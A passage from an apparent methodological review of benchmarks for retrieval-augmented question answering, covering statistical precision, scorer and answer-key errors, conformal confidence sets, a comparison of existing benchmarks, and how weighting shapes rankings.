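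When the text is insufficient, PFaithBench counts a correct answer from memory as a fault, termed internal knowledge leakage. This is appropriate when the model is instructed to use only the text. The protocol allows answers from memory because no-context consistency would otherwise be impossible on any question the model can answer.

### Questions, answers and models

A difference between two conditions is much easier to detect if the tester calculates it for each question and then averages. Suppose a model's accuracy varies across 500 questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, and its scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.9. The standard error of the difference is 1.9 points if the tester treats the conditions as separate samples, but 0.6 points if the tester averages the differences for each question. This gain requires no extra testing, as Miller points out for comparisons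 between models.

Treating the many answers to one question as independent has the opposite effect and makes the results look too precise. Ten thousand responses at 50% accuracy seem to have a standard error of 0.5 points. But they come from only 500 questions, and if difficulty is evenly spread the true figure is about 1.4. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term for answers that belong together:

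SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all pairs of different answers within the same cluster, s̄ is the average score, and n is the number of answers. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

An equivalent method is to resample whole questions, each with all its wordings and answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method. According to Messing (2026), which it cites, typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. Testers can use the Python library described in *evalci* (2026) for paired and clustered comparisons.

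*A Calibrated Instrument* also uses two checks that the protocol should copy. One is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model under identical conditions. If this comparison shows an effect, something is wrong with the method. The other is an equivalence test, in which the tester decides beforehand what drop in accuracy would be negligible, say two points, and claims robustness to noise only if the whole confidence interval for the drop lies below that threshold. A statistically insignificant drop is not enough to show robustness, because the test may have been too small to detect a real one.

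More questions and more answers make each model's score more precise, but they don't add models. Yet a claim that noise-prone models are more faithful is a claim about models, and its uncertainty comes mainly from how many of them the tester has. The number needed to detect a correlation r is approximately

N = (2.80 / artanh r)² + 3,

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. That is 29 models for a correlation of 0.5, 14 for 0.7 and 85 for 0.3. Errors in the scores raise the number further. If random error makes up 20% of the variance of each property between models, a true correlation of 0.5 shows up as 0.4 and takes 47 models to detect.

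Few studies come close to measuring what a unified benchmark would have to. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) compared the size of ten small models with how much their accuracy varied across prompts. The correlations on five datasets ranged from −0.24 to 0.47, and none were significant. They conclude that size is a poor guide to robustness. With only ten models, however, even a true correlation of 0.5 would reach significance only about 31% of the time.

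PFaithBench's 39 entries exceed the minimum of 29 models, but 24 of them come from just 12 Qwen models, each run with and without reasoning. Models from one family share much of their training, so their results are clustered, just as results on paraphrases of the same question are. A benchmark meant to study relations between properties should include models from as many developers as possible. At 60,000 responses per model, 29 models would still require about 1.7 million responses.

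Studying these properties doesn't always require many models. For example, a benchmark can test whether distractors and irrelevant texts affect the same questions by measuring the correlation between their effects within one model, and 500 questions are enough to detect a correlation of about 0.13. The result would be weak evidence about other models.

### When the scorer is at fault

All of this assumes that the scorer can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Karmakar and Chatterjee showed in May 2026 that scoring can fail badly. They gave five small models 500 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge with several prompts, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning. The scorer checked only the first character of each response, so it took the "L" in "Let's look at the options" as the answer and marked it wrong, even if the response ended with the correct letter.

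Apparent accuracy with the reasoning prompt was 72 to 88% lower than with the other prompts. The researchers had kept the full responses, so they could repair the scoring without running the experiment again. For one repair, they appended "Final answer:" to each finished response and let the model add a single letter:

| Model | Average over other prompts | Reasoning prompt, first character | Reasoning prompt, after repair |
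|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.7% | 10.4% | 89.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2% | 18.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.3% | 12.8% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.1% | 9.8% | 73.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.5% | 19.8% | 78.6% |

The faulty scorer also changed the models' ranking. It moved Qwen from first place to fourth and put Gemma first, though Gemma was the weakest with the other prompts. A simpler repair, which searched the responses for phrases such as "the correct answer is", recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy overall. It recovered less for Qwen (76.4%), whose responses sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit.

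A scorer does limited harm to comparisons if it is equally strict in every condition, but it can mislead when a condition changes how a model writes. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with and without a distractor, but writes longer answers when there is one. If the scorer accepts 95% of the short correct answers and 85% of the long ones, measured accuracy falls from 76% to 68%, and the model wrongly appears to be less accurate with noise. Conflicting text probably carries the greatest risk of this error, since a careful model will lengthen its answer with a warning.

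RAGStress has a similar scorer, which takes the first letter from A to D in a response. Unless the scorer requires the letter to stand alone, it would count a response that opens "Based on the documents" as B. The near-perfect scores with clean documents suggest that this rarely happened there, but they don't rule it out for the corrupted documents.

Using a language model as the scorer avoids these problems but introduces others. In *UTILMEM* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of conversational assistants, two judge calls rated 1,717 answers for robustness to noise on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings had a correlation of 0.85 but were identical for only 43% of the answers, and one judge was stricter by 0.39 points on average. If the judge changed between two conditions, this difference in strictness alone would look like an effect. The four labels in the protocol leave less room for such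 differences than a ten-point scale, and people should check a sample from every condition.

*EnterpriseRAG* (2026), which tests how models cope with flawed search results in companies, compared three judges on the same responses. The judges agreed closely on its robustness measures and ranked the models in the same order. They may share a bias, however, so their agreement does not show that they are right.

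The answer key can also be wrong, which makes an agent that solves a task and is confident about it look overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of its original 50 airline-booking tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped these tasks, accuracy rose and the agents' confidence matched their results much better.

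### Adding confidence

A model may give the same answer with and without noise but become less sure of it. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, measured this for eight RAG methods on eight datasets, which they converted to multiple choice. They used conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones:

1. Take some questions with known answers (the calibration set) and record the probability that the model gives to each correct option.
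2. Find the threshold that the correct option reaches in, say, 90% of cases. Suppose it is 20%.
3. On a new question, put every option with a probability of at least 20% into the set.

If the model gives Ernaux 60%, Gurnah 25%, Atwood 10% and Murakami 5%, the set contains Ernaux and Gurnah. Over many questions, about 90% of the sets will contain the right answer if the new questions resemble the calibration questions. The sets are larger when the model spreads its probability over more answers.

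The more accurate RAG methods tended to produce smaller sets (correlation −0.76). The exception was REPLUG, which runs the model on each document separately and then combines the probabilities. On CRAG, a set of general factual questions, REPLUG was about as accurate as plain RAG (67% against 68%), but its sets averaged 3.72 options, against 2.29 for plain RAG. A benchmark that measured only accuracy would miss this difference.

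To test the effect of noise, Nguyen and colleagues added ten random documents to the ten the search had found. Little changed on programming questions that the model could mostly answer from memory. On two other datasets, accuracy and certainty both fell for most methods. Accuracy and certainty usually do fall together, yet the abstract reports that noise breaks the link between them.

They also split one health dataset by whether the model could answer without documents. On the questions it couldn't answer, retrieval improved accuracy but left the model's confidence about the same, which is odd given that the model now had the evidence. Detecting this requires both the split and the measure of confidence.

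Asking a model how confident it is works less well, at least for small models. On the hard questions of MMLU-Pro, Karmakar and Chatterjee's five models stated confidence 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. With one prompt, only 0.2% of Mistral 7B's answers about film reviews included a confidence that the software could read. The share of the protocol's 20 answers that match the most common one is a rough substitute for stated confidence.

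### How existing benchmarks compare

| Benchmark | Kinds of text | Same questions in each condition? | What the protocol would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaier and colleagues | All six conditions | Apparently, though noise scores may cover fewer | Repeated answers, paraphrases, scoring that accepts long answers |
| Chen and colleagues (RGB) | Noisy, irrelevant, conflicting, none | Partly | Consistency, interaction |
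| Hagström and colleagues (CUB) | Original, conflicting, irrelevant, none | Mostly | Distractors, repeated answers, paraphrases |
| Yang and colleagues (RAGStress) | Original, four kinds of corruption, a mixture, none | Yes | Irrelevant text, consistency, a statement of reliability |
| Zhang, Koyejo and Yang | Irrelevant, none | Yes | Relevant text, and with it faithfulness |
| Zhang, Peng and colleagues (PFaithBench) | Original, counterfactual, insufficient | Yes, within each pair | Distractors, answers without text |
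| *EnterpriseRAG* | Noisy, incomplete, conflicting | No, one kind per case | Matched conditions |
| Nguyen and colleagues (URAG) | Retrieved, retrieved with random documents, none | Yes | Conflicting text, paraphrases |
| Ru and colleagues (RAGChecker) | Ordinary search results | Only one condition | Edited texts |
| Rabanser and colleagues | None of these; agents carry out tasks | Yes, with five runs and five paraphrases | Everything about the use of texts |

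Shaier and colleagues' 2024 study still covers the most kinds of text, and later benchmarks mostly improved on it in one respect at a time. However, its protocol varies the position of the distractor but not of the evidence, and its edited texts only imitate news. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a minimal evaluation card that would also show how performance depends on the position of the evidence and on how current the facts are.

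### One score or a profile

Someone choosing one system from a table of 30, with eight measures for each, will combine the figures somehow, perhaps by looking at whichever column comes first. A published total at least makes the weights visible. Developers also need a single target when they tune a system. Even Hagström and colleagues, who report each kind of text separately, chose the settings of their techniques by the average across all kinds.

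The trouble is that the weights can decide the winner. For the four pairs of model and technique that CUB lists as the best compromises on Natural Questions, let w be the weight of faithfulness and 1 − w that of no-context consistency:

| Model and technique | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.64 | Total at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, fine-tuning | 60.3 | 64.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, ACD | 62.5 | 63.9 | 65.6 |
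| Qwen2.5 32B, ACD | 61.7 | 62.9 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, multi-agent | 66.2 | 64.2 | 62.0 |

Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the multi-agent pair from first to last and the fine-tuned pair from last to first. The two tie at a weight of 27.04/(27.04 + 15.08), or about 0.64, which is their difference in consistency divided by the sum of their two differences. The two ACD pairs don't come first at any weight, even though no other pair on the list beats either of them on both properties. Ranking by a weighted total of these scores always puts one of the extremes first, so it is a bad way to choose a balanced system.

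The weight at which the leader changes also depends on the list of candidates. CUB's list seems to omit GPT-4.1 with the multi-agent set-up. If that configuration replaces the small Qwen model, the leader changes at a weight of about 0.74.

However, the weights can be based on frequency and harm rather than taste. If a wrong answer does the same harm for every kind of text, each kind should be weighted by how often it occurs. In *EnterpriseRAG*, 447 cases with noisy text came from real usage logs, but only 27 with conflicts and 12 with missing information. The researchers created the other 497 cases because the logs had so few of the last two kinds. If those logs are typical, noise robustness would make up 92% of a total weighted by frequency. But following a wrong price list once may do more harm than a dozen muddled answers, so frequency has to be multiplied by harm, and both depend on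 the user.

One of the weaker warnings about totals comes from Yang and colleagues, who write that systems rank differently on a mixed collection of documents and in the worst case. In their own figures, the five models rank in the same order by their score on the mixture as by their lowest score in any single condition. If the scores are first averaged over the three levels of severity, Claude Sonnet 4 overtakes DeepSeek R1 in the worst case, by 0.6 points. Every model does far worse in the worst case, so the two tests do measure different things, but they rank the models almost identically.

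Rabanser and colleagues report twelve measures in four groups (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) and average the first three groups into an overall score. They leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters, as when an agent behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Instead, they treat safety as a condition that a system has to meet before its other scores count.

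Their profile shows why the total score should be reported with its components. Most agents coped well with faults in their tools, but they differed considerably in how they handled reworded instructions. The calculation of robustness to rewording is less convincing, because it divides the accuracy with reworded instructions by the original accuracy and caps the result at 1. An agent that fails ten tasks it used to solve and solves ten it used to fail still gets a perfect 1, so even a detailed profile can hide such changes if its components are averages.

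The same approach would work for question answering. A hospital might require that a system follow at least 95% of the updates to the hospital's guidelines and lose no more than ten points on its worst-hit questions. It could then rank the systems that pass by a weighted total, using weights it chooses. Because other users will want different limits, this is possible only if the benchmark publishes the labelled answers as well as the scores.
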